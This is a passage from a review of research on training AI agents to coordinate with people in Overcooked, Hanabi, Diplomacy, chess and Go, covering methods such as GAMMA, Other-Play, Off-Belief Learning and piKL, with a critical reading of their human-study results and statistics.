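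Their own method, GAMMA, deals with a limit of any fixed population, which is that it contains only so many partners. GAMMA trains a model that can generate new ones. The model learns from recorded games, either between simulated agents or between people. An encoder *q* reads a game τ and summarizes one player's style as a code *z* of 16 numbers. A decoder *p* takes the code and the game so far, and gives a probability for each action the player might take next. Training maximizes

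E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(a<sub>t</sub> | z, τ<sub>0..t−1</sub>) ] − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term is high when the decoder predicts the recorded actions *a*<sub>t</sub> well. The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the codes move away from a standard normal distribution. Because of this penalty, a code drawn at random from that distribution will usually produce a sensible player, often one whose style lies between those in the data. The agent then trains with a newly drawn partner in every game.

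A "human-adaptive" version also uses a little human data. It trains the model further on human games, computes the average code *z̄* of those games, and draws partners from around *z̄*, so the agent trains with partners that resemble people.

Eighty people played with nine agents. Two of the simulated populations came from methods that aim for more variety than FCP does. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) rewards agents for behaving differently from one another. CoMeDi trains agents to score well with copies of themselves but badly with the other agents, and includes a safeguard against deliberate sabotage. The table shows the average scores Liang and colleagues reported for agents playing with people.

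| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| FCP population with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi population with GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| MEP population with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human clone (PPO<sub>BC</sub>) | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Human data with GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
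| MEP population and human data, human-adaptive GAMMA | 91.1 | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the average score for every simulated population, although the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = .64). With human data alone, it helped in only one of the two kitchens. The human-adaptive version scored highest in both. Liang and colleagues put its advantage over the most competitive earlier methods at 60% and 43%. In the table, however, its advantage over the best earlier method is about 20% in Counter Circuit (over MEP) and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter (over the human clone), and the 9% is not significant (p = .43).

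The CoMeDi rows show that GAMMA can blend the strategies in its data but can't supply a missing one. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, so partners generated from its games didn't either, and the agent was unprepared for people who did.

Most randomly drawn partners will teach an agent little once it plays fairly well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, therefore added a second program that searches for partners the agent can't yet handle. Their method, GOAT, starts from a finished GAMMA model and does not change it any further. The search program picks a code, the model turns it into a partner, and the partner plays one game with its own copy and one with the agent. The difference between the two scores is the regret:

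regret = V(π<sub>P</sub>, π<sub>P</sub>) − V(π<sub>P</sub>, π<sub>C</sub>),

where V is the expected score, π<sub>P</sub> the partner and π<sub>C</sub> the agent. The search program learns to raise the regret and the agent learns to lower it.

If a partner scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent, the regret is 60. This partner can cooperate well, but the agent hasn't learned to work with it. A partner who just stands in a corner scores 0 with its copy, so the regret can't be above 0, however badly the agent does. Searching for high regret therefore avoids useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues searched only for low scores, the search produced poor players, including one that stood still in a corner.

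Forty people each played six games, one with GOAT and one with each of five other agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from MEP or from MEP with GAMMA. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. However, Liang and colleagues' human-adaptive agent had beaten MEP and MEP with GAMMA by at least 10 points in that kitchen, so higher scores may have been possible. GOAT was not compared with that agent, so we can't tell from this study whether it is better to train with difficult partners or with human-like ones.

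The statistics in the GOAT study also look implausibly strong. One p-value is about 10<sup>−180</sup>, but each agent played only about 40 games across the two kitchens, and a t-test on so few games could hardly produce a value that small. The researchers probably treated many observations from each game as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The GAMMA study, with a p-value of about 10<sup>−112</sup>, may have the same problem.

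### Varied kitchens

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Its method, CEC, uses ordinary self-play but keeps changing the kitchen during training. A program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places onions, plates, pots and serving areas at random where the cooks can reach them, and may rotate the result. It can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> different kitchens. The researchers kept the standard five out of training, so an agent tested in them faces a new kitchen as well as a new partner.

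An agent that trains in a single kitchen can do well by memorizing which square to walk to and when to press a button, but this doesn't work when the kitchen keeps changing. Jha and colleagues tested agents in 100 newly generated kitchens. CEC agents could still cook, but FCP agents scored zero in every kitchen. Agents trained with E3T, a form of self-play in which one cook's actions are partly random and the agent learns to predict what its partner will do, also scored zero in all of them.

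Eighty people then played 200-step games with the agents, half of them in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP (p < .001) and also did better than ordinary self-play, although FCP and ordinary self-play had both trained in the kitchen used for the test. Self-play can therefore produce a decent partner for people if the training kitchens vary enough. Varied kitchens are not the only way to produce one, because E3T scored higher than CEC after training only in the test kitchen with a somewhat unpredictable partner.

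Training in varied kitchens also doesn't get rid of conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that, among agents trained separately by CEC's method, some preferred to carry an onion clockwise in Coordination Ring and others counterclockwise. In a simpler game, where two agents must go to the same one of two goals, CEC agents coped well when the goals moved. But when the partner was unfamiliar too, they scored only about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

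Those agents came from a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play, or CECP, which combines the two kinds of variety. First, several agents train separately in self-play over generated kitchens. Early, middle and late snapshots of six of them make up a set of 18 partners. Then a new agent trains with a random partner from this set in a random kitchen. At each step, it must also predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, given what it has seen so far and its own action. This depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict well. Its training objective is

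J = expected score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets how much the predictions count.

The researchers randomly assigned 73 people to the Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring kitchen. Each person played one 200-step game with each of CECP, CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, an agent that earns extra reward for identifying its partner. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others across the two kitchens, although it had never trained in either.

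CECP had the best results with people, even though its partners were the least varied, as measured by how much the partners in each population differed in what they did in the same situation. The average difference was 0.30 for CECP, 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Especially varied partners don't seem to explain CECP's results, and varied kitchens and the prediction task may have contributed more. Simulated games between separately trained agents went worse without the prediction task, but people never played with a version that lacked it. CECP's lead over CEC with people could therefore come from the partners, the predictions or both.

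### Whether better scores mean better partners

Participants in the CECP study rated agents from 1 to 5 on adapting, consistency, human-likeness, getting in their way and being frustrating. They rated CECP, which also had the best score, highest for adapting and lowest for frustration and getting in the way. The paper claims no such lead on consistency or human-likeness, so its case that CECP is a good partner rests on adapting and staying out of the way.

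In Jha and colleagues' study, which used similar questions, E3T got the best score, but people rated CEC as the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating. CEC also collided with people the least. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gave way more readily, which is pleasant for the person but can mean fewer soups get delivered, especially if the person is playing badly.

Human-likeness ratings also don't always match scores. Liang and colleagues report that people rated CoMeDi with GAMMA among the most human-like agents in both kitchens, but it had the third-lowest score of the nine agents in Multi-strategy Counter. Strouse and colleagues found that people preferred the clone-trained agent to the agent from the population that had trained together (p = .003), although they delivered about as many soups with either.

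We shouldn't read too much into the differences between the questions, however. Jha and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.87 for their survey. This statistic measures how strongly the answers to different questions rise and fall together, and its maximum is 1. They take the high value as a sign that the ratings are reliable, but it also suggests that people's answers to different questions partly reflected the same general impression of the agent.

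The CECP study includes a more direct test of adaptability. The researchers paired CECP agents with simulated partners at early, middle and late stages of training, and compared what the agents did in the same situation. In one Coordination Ring example, the agent holds an onion, the top pot has two onions and the nearer pot on the right has one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, since the partner will probably bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to complete the top pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. In all five kitchens, the agents' actions depended on the partner's stage of training more than chance would explain (p < .001). Since the situations were the same, the agents must have used what they had seen of the partner earlier in the game.

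The evidence from games with people is less direct. The researchers trained a classifier to infer a partner's stage of training from the CECP agent's internal state, then applied it to games with people. The people it classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, but the link was weak. CECP agents also predicted people's movements better than chance, despite training on no human data, and predicted better in games where the team scored more. The researchers suggest that skilled people are easier to predict, which would mean that good prediction is partly a result of having a good partner and not only a cause of good teamwork.

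### Why the scores don't belong in one table

The scores from these studies can't be compared directly to find the best agent. Carroll and colleagues counted points over 400 steps, Strouse and colleagues counted deliveries over 300, and Jha and colleagues used games of 200 steps. Dividing by the number of steps does not solve this, because every game starts with empty pots. A team that delivers its first soup at step 60 and another every 30 steps after that would deliver 5 soups in a 200-step game and 12 in a 400-step game, which is 2.5 soups per 100 steps in the first and 3 in the second.

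Participants' experience with the game also differs between studies. About half of the participants in Liang and colleagues' study were new to Overcooked, and their scores rose as they played more games. Participants in Strouse and colleagues' study played 20 games each, while those in the CECP study played six each after a tutorial. Random ordering makes comparisons within a study fair, but it doesn't correct for differences in practice between studies.

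Agents with the same name can be quite different. FCP came first in Strouse and colleagues' study, but Liang and colleagues' version, which used a much smaller partner population, came last of nine in their Counter Circuit games. Scores can also change when the same team repeats a test. FCP with GAMMA scored 77.8 in Counter Circuit in an earlier round of Liang and colleagues' human study, which they label outdated, and 57.9 in the final round.

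It is safer to compare agents that played with the same group of people in the same kitchens, but some pairs of agents have not been tested this way. For example, E3T beat CEC in one study and CECP beat CEC in another, but none of these studies paired people with both E3T and CECP.

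## Hanabi experiments with real people

In Hanabi, if an agent and a person attach different meanings to the same hint, they may not notice until a play fails or one of them discards a card the team needed. This differs from Overcooked, where an agent with unfamiliar habits mostly gets in its partner's way, and the partner can see this and step aside.

### The second meaning of a hint

Bard and colleagues describe a player who holds a red 1, which is playable, and a yellow 1, which isn't. A teammate could point out both 1s but instead points out the red card. The hint's literal meaning is only that the card is red. But the teammate would have little reason to mention it if it weren't playable, so the player can safely play it without knowing its rank. Bard and colleagues note that even beginners give and act on hints like this in their first game.

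*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reanalyzes 2,040 games from a 2017 study in which 228 people played with hand-programmed agents, one of three drawn at random for each game. Outer chooses hints that convey a lot of information, while Intentional and Full choose hints to get the person to make a particular move next. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities for the person's hand, 39% per hint compared with about 36% for the other two. But when people played a card right after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with the others. People probably took Outer's hints as suggestions to play, which they often weren't. Teams averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional.

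Self-play agents also give hints a second meaning, but often one that no person would guess. In 2020, Hu and colleagues examined agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. One agent hinted a particular color to get its partner to discard their first card. Suppose the color is white. A person who learns that their fourth card is white will probably keep or play it rather than discard their first. If the person later hints white to point out a useful card, the agent may discard its own first card. An agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

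Codes like this can be very efficient. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards and can play or discard any of them, so there are ten possible moves. There are also ten possible hints, one for each of the five colors and five ranks. A pair that assigned one hint to each move could request almost any move directly, though a hint can only name a color or rank that the partner holds. The hints can be assigned to moves in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways. The twelve SAD agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves but only 2.52 when paired with one another.

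### Other-Play

In the same paper, Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a method that makes many of these codes useless during training. It relies on a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabeling the game without changing its rules or rewards. There are 5! = 120 ways to rearrange Hanabi's five colors. The ranks have no such symmetry because players must build each stack from 1 to 5.

Training works as follows:

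1. Before each game, the program draws a random rearrangement of the colors for each player.
2. Each copy of the agent sees the entire game in its own colors, including the cards, the stacks and the hints. What one sees as white, the other may see as blue.
3. The program translates each player's moves between the two versions, and the agent learns from the score as usual.

If an agent now hints white to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see a blue hint in one game and a green hint in the next. The partner sees white only a fifth of the time, so the code usually fails. The partner can still use the literal content of the hint, because its stacks change color along with the cards.

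In symbols, self-play looks for the policy that maximizes J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy. Other-Play maximizes

E<sub>φ</sub>[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy in the relabeled game.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a variant of their lever game in which one of the ten levers pays 0.9 points and the other nine pay 1. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play shuffles those nine levers during training, so agents that pick one of them average only 0.11 in training too. It can't shuffle the 0.9 lever with the others because that lever pays a different amount. Other-Play agents learn to pull it, and they earn 0.9 both with their own copies and with agents from other runs.

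But a person might not pull that lever. The argument depends on the levers having no labels, but real levers have positions, and many people might choose the first one. Other-Play finds a good choice for partners who reason the same way, but people may reason differently.

Other-Play also removes only codes that depend on which color is which. For example, an agent can still use any color hint to mean "play your fifth card", and one of the trained agents did.

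Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, without being told anything about either. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that a lucky deal would not favor either agent.

| Agent | Average score with people | Standard error | Games in which the team lost all three lives |
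|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 15.75 | 1.23 | 45% |
| Self-play | 9.15 | 1.18 | 85% |

The Other-Play agent scored higher than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = .004). This is good evidence that people did better with the Other-Play agent. It is weaker evidence that relabeling caused the difference, because the self-play agent was an already published model, not the same agent trained without relabeling.

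Teams in this test kept their points when they ran out of lives. Under the official rule, those games would have scored zero, so the self-play agent could have averaged at most 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 points and the Other-Play agent at most 13.75. In the games that Fukushima and colleagues reanalyzed, people and agents averaged 12.1 points counting the points kept after losing all lives, and 7.2 under the official rule.

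The self-play agent looked promising before it was tested with people. It averaged 20.99 points with agents from other runs that differed only in their random starting point. The Other-Play agents averaged 22.07 with one another, only about a point more, but with people the gap between the two agents was 6.6 points. Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easy first check, reasoning that agents that can't play with one another are unlikely to play well with people. The self-play agent's result shows that passing this check doesn't guarantee good play with people.

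### Off-Belief Learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had moved at random. A random player gives hints without regard to which cards are useful, so a green hint means only that the cards are green. But the agent also assumes that both players will play well from now on, so it still gives helpful hints, expecting its partner to make good use of the information. The method needs neither symmetries nor human data.

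The agent values a move *a*, given the history τ that it has seen, as

Q(a | τ) = E[ r(s, a) + V<sub>π₁</sub>(s′) ], with s drawn from B₀(τ).

Here B₀(τ) is the distribution of possible situations, including the agent's hidden cards, if all past moves were random. The immediate reward is r, and V<sub>π₁</sub>(s′) is the expected score from the next situation if both players follow the policy π₁ that the agent is learning.

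Hu and colleagues use a game about a pet to show why the two assumptions have to differ. Alice can see whether the pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and earn the team 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns the team 0.5 points.

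Self-play agents use the lamp as a code, but half of them use "on" for a cat and half for a dog. When agents from different runs play together, they score 10 about half the time and −10 the other half, or roughly zero on average. An agent trained for a partner who always moves at random takes the 1 point, since showing such a partner the pet would not help. The off-belief agent ignores the lamp, because a random player might switch it on for either pet. It gives up 5 points to remove the barrier, on the assumption that Bob will use what he sees, and scores 10 − 5 = 5 points every time.

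For Hanabi, a neural network first learns to guess a player's hidden hand from games between random players. During training, the program replaces the agent's real hand with one drawn from these guesses, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply, and trains the agent on the result. The agent gains nothing by learning any secret code in the partner's earlier hints, because the code would carry information only about the real hand, which has been replaced.

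Hu and colleagues prove that the method has only one solution for a given assumption about past moves, so separate training runs should produce the same policy. They can also repeat the training in levels. A level 1 agent treats past moves as random, a level 2 agent treats them as the moves of a level 1 agent, and so on. The table shows average scores with three kinds of partner. The last is a clone trained to imitate human players, using about 241,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena.

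| Agent | With its own copy | With an agent from another run | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score almost 21 points together without any conventions. They know both the color and rank of more than 60% of the cards they play. Conventions reappear at higher levels, but they develop from useful literal hints. A level 1 agent that wants its partner to play a card may hint the color or the rank first, depending on which is more likely to reveal a playable card. A level 2 agent learns what that choice implies about the cards.

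Other-Play agents mostly use rank hints to get cards played, whereas the clone and the level 4 agent use both colors and ranks. This may explain why the higher-level agents play better with the clone than Other-Play agents do. Hu and colleagues present the results as progress in coordinating with humans, but no people played in this study, and the evidence is the score with the clone.

In a later study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) recruited 241 people to play with a range of agents, including Other-Play and levels 1, 2 and 4 of Off-Belief Learning. They found that the team's score only weakly predicted which agents people preferred. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* also collected ratings from 94 people, who each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with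 a reinforcement learning agent.

Before the games with people, Siu and colleagues paired each agent with many other agents, including rule-based ones. Other-Play averaged 16.4 points with this mixed group, compared with 13.5 for the level 4 agent, but the level 4 agent scored higher with the human clone. An agent that plays well with a variety of other programs therefore isn't necessarily the best partner for a program that plays like a person.

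### A clone of one person

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, an agent Kantack built using only 376 human decisions, all of which he made himself while playing Hanabi. Cyclone won a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where he worked.

Cyclone scores each possible move on twelve factors that players had suggested, such as the chance that a card is playable or that it is safe to discard. It multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a successful play has a weight of 1 and a safe discard has a weight of 0.1. If a card is certainly safe to discard and has a 50% chance of being playable, discarding it is worth 0.1 and playing it is worth 0.5, so the agent plays it.

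Kantack first adjusted the agent's weights to match the moves he had made as often as possible, reaching 64%. He then used this clone as the partner for a second version, whose weights he adjusted to raise the team's score. The second version was the contest entry.

It learned to complement the clone. It puts more weight than the clone on discarding, which Kantack interprets as sparing its partner from having to discard, and over six times as much weight on getting its partner to play a playable card. It avoids singling out cards that aren't playable when it gives hints, but it is less ready than the clone to assume that a card its partner singles out can be played, which makes sense because people sometimes single out cards for other reasons.

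In the contest, 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents, none of which they had played with before. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an agent that Kantack labels SAD "off-belief". The label combines the names of two different methods, so the result isn't a clear test of Off-Belief Learning.

Kantack calls Cyclone's 16.5 a record for playing with people, ahead of Other-Play's 15.75. But the difference is smaller than the standard error of the Other-Play score, and the two agents played with different people. He also suggests that Cyclone may be a better partner than a person. In an earlier test, pairs of people averaged 17 points, while a person with Cyclone averaged more than 20. That test involved only two people, however, and Cyclone scored much less with the 21 people in the contest.

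### Strangers paired with agents and experts

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, made a larger comparison between artificial and human partners. They trained a clone on about 235,000 games from Board Game Arena. It predicted 64% of human moves in games it had not seen and averaged 19.72 points with its own copy. (Other researchers could not easily build on such work because, as *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) notes, the human games and clones behind it had stayed private.)

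Their first agent, BR-BC, is a best response to this clone. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone, which Hu and colleagues consider suspiciously high given how much weaker the clone is. An agent trained this way can discover odd moves that the clone happens to answer well only because the human games contained nothing similar. The same moves might confuse a real person.

They designed their second agent, piKL3, to avoid this problem in three steps:

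1. They improve the clone by letting it look ahead before it moves, while keeping it close to human play. Varying how close it stays produces simulated people of different skill levels.
2. They train an agent to play well with these simulated people, with a penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make.
3. During real games, the agent also looks ahead to catch serious mistakes in situations it never met in training.

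Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through social media, a board game forum and Hanabi chat groups. Each tester played one game with BR-BC, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players could not chat, everyone had a random username, and the agents waited before moving so that their speed would not give them away. Games in which the team lost all its lives counted as zero. The table shows average scores and standard errors, grouped by testers' self-described skill.

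| Testers | With human experts | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Testers scored higher on average with either agent than with human experts, but expert testers scored highest with other experts. The overall leads of 2.6 points for piKL3 and 2.2 for BR-BC are uncertain, since each has a standard error of about 1.9 if we treat the averages as independent. The same testers played with all three partners, so comparing each tester's own scores might give a clearer answer, but the averages alone don't allow this.

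The ranking also depends on who took part. The 42 testers below expert level averaged 11.7 points with human expert partners, 16.7 with BR-BC and 16.5 with piKL3. A quarter of the testers were experts. If each group's averages had stayed the same, the human expert partners would have tied with BR-BC had about 45% of the testers been experts, and with piKL3 at about 56%.

Much of the difference probably came from lost games. The beginners' average score and standard error with human experts fit a record of about ten losses in 17 games and an average of about 22 points in the rest. The figures for piKL3 suggest about six losses and a similar average in the remaining games.

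The agents may have done better with weaker players because each partner suited the people it was used to. Hu and colleagues point out that experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions and mostly play with people they know. The agents learned from a website with a broader mix of players. An indirect hint that works well with another expert may not work with a beginner. Differences in individual skill are a less plausible explanation, since the experts averaged more than 23 points with one another.

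So a partner can outscore expert humans without being better at Hanabi in general. The higher score also doesn't show that the agents are human-like, because the lower-scoring partners were human. The agents may still have played more like a typical tester than the experts did. Hu and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the moves, or by including the clone and people of average skill as partners. Without those partners, we can't tell how much the agents gained from best-response training and how much from learning how ordinary people play.

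The experiment also doesn't show whether piKL3 adapts to its partner. It could have learned to, because it trained with simulated people of several skill levels and keeps track of the game so far. But a fixed way of playing that suits most people could produce the same averages.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues had experts play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with BR-BC (p = .097). They reached the perfect score of 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with BR-BC (p = .058). These results favor piKL3, but not conclusively, especially since each expert contributed several games.

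Experts scored 2.9 points more with piKL3 and 4.3 points more with BR-BC here than in the first experiment. The agents were the same, so the difference must have come from the people or the conditions. The experts may have learned how the agents play, but they also knew they were playing with a machine, were paid for each point, and may have been stronger players than the 14 experts among the testers.

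## Staying close to human moves while playing to win

The penalty that kept piKL3 close to human play in Hanabi comes from work on chess, Go and Diplomacy. Researchers have measured human-likeness in these games on recorded games, and strength in matches against other programs, without recruiting human partners. DORA, a Diplomacy agent trained entirely by self-play, played one version of the game better than top players but did poorly in games with agents built from human data.

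### DORA in two-player and seven-player Diplomacy

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible sets of orders in a turn. DORA therefore uses one neural network to propose promising sets of orders and another to estimate each player's expected score from a position. On each turn of a training game, the program takes up to 50 proposals per player, computes an approximate equilibrium among them, and trains both networks on the result. To find good orders that the first network missed, it also picks a place on the map, randomly changes the orders of the units around it, and adds the best variation to the proposals if it improves on them.

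In their 2021 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA in a two-player variant in which France fights Austria on the full map. Five leading players of the variant, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA and could practice as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and 73% of the points as France, the harder side, for an average of 87%.

The researchers corrected this figure for luck. DORA often chooses at random among several sets of orders, as a good player must to avoid being predictable. Sometimes its choice suits what the opponent did. After each turn, the researchers estimated how much better the choice had turned out than DORA's average choice would have, and subtracted the difference. The corrected average was 78%. None of the five players had a winning record against DORA, but its strategy was still far from an equilibrium, since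 a program trained only to beat it won at least 86% of their games.

The seven-player game went differently. The table shows average scores when one agent plays with six copies of another. An even share is 14.3%.

| Other agent | One copy of it among six DORAs | One DORA among six copies of it |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet (imitates human games) | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| SearchBot (networks trained on human games, plus a one-turn search) | 1.1% | 11.0% |
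| HumanDNVI-NPU (self-play that starts from human games) | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| DORA from another training run | 3.2% | 7.5% |

Six DORAs easily beat any outsider, but a single DORA scores less than an even share against every group except the DipNets. Its 22.8% against the DipNets isn't impressive, because SearchBot scored 49.4% in the same position and a newer imitation network scored 23.4% without search or self-play.

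Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the rule that a support order must exactly match the move it supports. Suppose two neighbors want to take a province from a third player. Either can move in with the other's support, as long as both expect the same arrangement. If both expect to attack, their units block each other, and if both expect to support, neither moves. Six DORAs share expectations about many such choices that an outsider lacks.

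The last row of the table is the best evidence for this explanation. The two DORAs were trained by the same method, so a difference in skill can hardly explain why each did badly among copies of the other.

Starting from human games helped, but the benefit faded with further training. HumanDNVI-NPU began with networks trained on human games, and throughout its training it considered only moves that the original human-trained network proposed. Playing against six SearchBots, it scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates but 28.4% after 300,000. At 100,000 updates, it scored 34.3%, while a version whose proposals could change during training scored 20.5%.

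Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, measured how well these agents predict the orders people gave their units in 226 recorded games. DORA's top choice matched the person's order 29.1% of the time, and HumanDNVI-NPU's matched it 37.8%. Both predicted poorly compared with a network that only imitates people, much as self-play agents did in Overcooked.

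### A price on unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues' own method, piKL, keeps the agent close to human play whenever it chooses a move, instead of relying on a human-like start. Player *i* tries to maximize

U<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) = u<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) − λ · KL(π<sub>i</sub> ‖ τ<sub>i</sub>),

where u<sub>i</sub> is the player's expected score, π<sub>−i</sub> stands for the other players' policies, and τ<sub>i</sub> is the anchor policy, which imitates people. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

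KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) ),

is zero when the two policies are identical, and grows as the agent puts more weight on moves that people rarely choose. The number λ is the price of departing from human play. With a very large λ the agent copies people, and with λ at zero it only tries to score.

Let Q(a) be the expected score of move *a*, given what the other players are likely to do. At the best compromise, Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every move, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting some probability from one move to another. Solving for π(a) gives

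π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ ).

The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the value of the move. In Diplomacy, Q(a) depends on the other players, who choose their moves in the same way. The program therefore repeats the calculation hundreds of times, with each player responding to the others' earlier choices. Early rounds include some extra randomness that fades with repetition, so the formula above describes the agent's choices in the limit.

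Suppose a player has two moves. People choose move A 80% of the time, and it is worth 0.20. They choose move B 20% of the time, and it is worth 0.30. The odds of B against A are then

(0.2 / 0.8) × exp( (0.30 − 0.20) / λ ).

With λ = 1, the exponential is about 1.11 and the agent plays B about 22% of the time, only slightly more often than people do. With λ = 0.1, the exponential is about 2.72 and it plays B 40% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the exponential is about 22,000 and it plays B more than 99.9% of the time.

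At λ = 0.1, the agent still plays the worse move most of the time because that mix gives it the highest expected score after the penalty. Always playing B would score 0.30 on average, but the penalty of 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16, would reduce that to 0.14. Copying people exactly would incur no penalty and score 0.22. Playing B 40% of the time scores about 0.23 after the penalty.

The formula also limits how strange a move can be. Suppose people almost always choose one move and choose another one time in a million. The agent will prefer the rare move only if it is worth at least λ × log(1,000,000), or 13.8λ, more. With λ = 0.1, the rare move would have to be worth 1.38 more, which is impossible in a game where the most a player can score is 1. With λ = 0.01, a difference of 0.14 is enough.

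Jacob and colleagues prove that the policy stays close to the anchor in games with any number of players, and gets closer as λ grows. For two-player zero-sum games, they also limit how much a player can lose by playing like a human, proving that neither player can gain more than λβ by switching strategies. Here β is log(1/τ), and τ is the human probability of the move people are least likely to make. If τ is one in a thousand and λ is 0.01, the most either player can gain is about 0.07. Seven-player Diplomacy has no such guarantee, so the effect on the agent's score there has to be measured by experiment.

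### Predicting chess and Go players

Chess and Go programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on moves that have done well so far or that a network rates as likely. If the network imitates people, this has much the same effect as the penalty in piKL, with an adjustable constant serving as λ. Jacob and colleagues added a small search of 50 continuations per move to networks that imitate chess players of particular ratings and to one that imitates Go professionals. The table shows how often each network's top choice matched the person's move, both without search and with the best of five search settings.

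| Players | Imitation alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

A moderate amount of search made the agents both much stronger and more human-like. With the setting that best predicted 1900-rated chess players and Go professionals, the agent won about 88% of its games against the imitation network alone in both chess and Go. When the search relied less on the network, the agent won about 94% in chess and 96% in Go, but it predicted human moves less accurately than the imitation network alone.

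Jacob and colleagues suggest that search helps because people plan ahead too. An imitation network may recognize a typical move without noticing that it loses a piece, which a good player would check for. The data support this, since the gain from search was larger for stronger chess players and when players had more time to think. For 1900-rated players, it was 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. Search without human guidance does not match human moves as well, however. KataGo, a top Go program trained by self-play, matched the professionals' moves only about 43% of the time.

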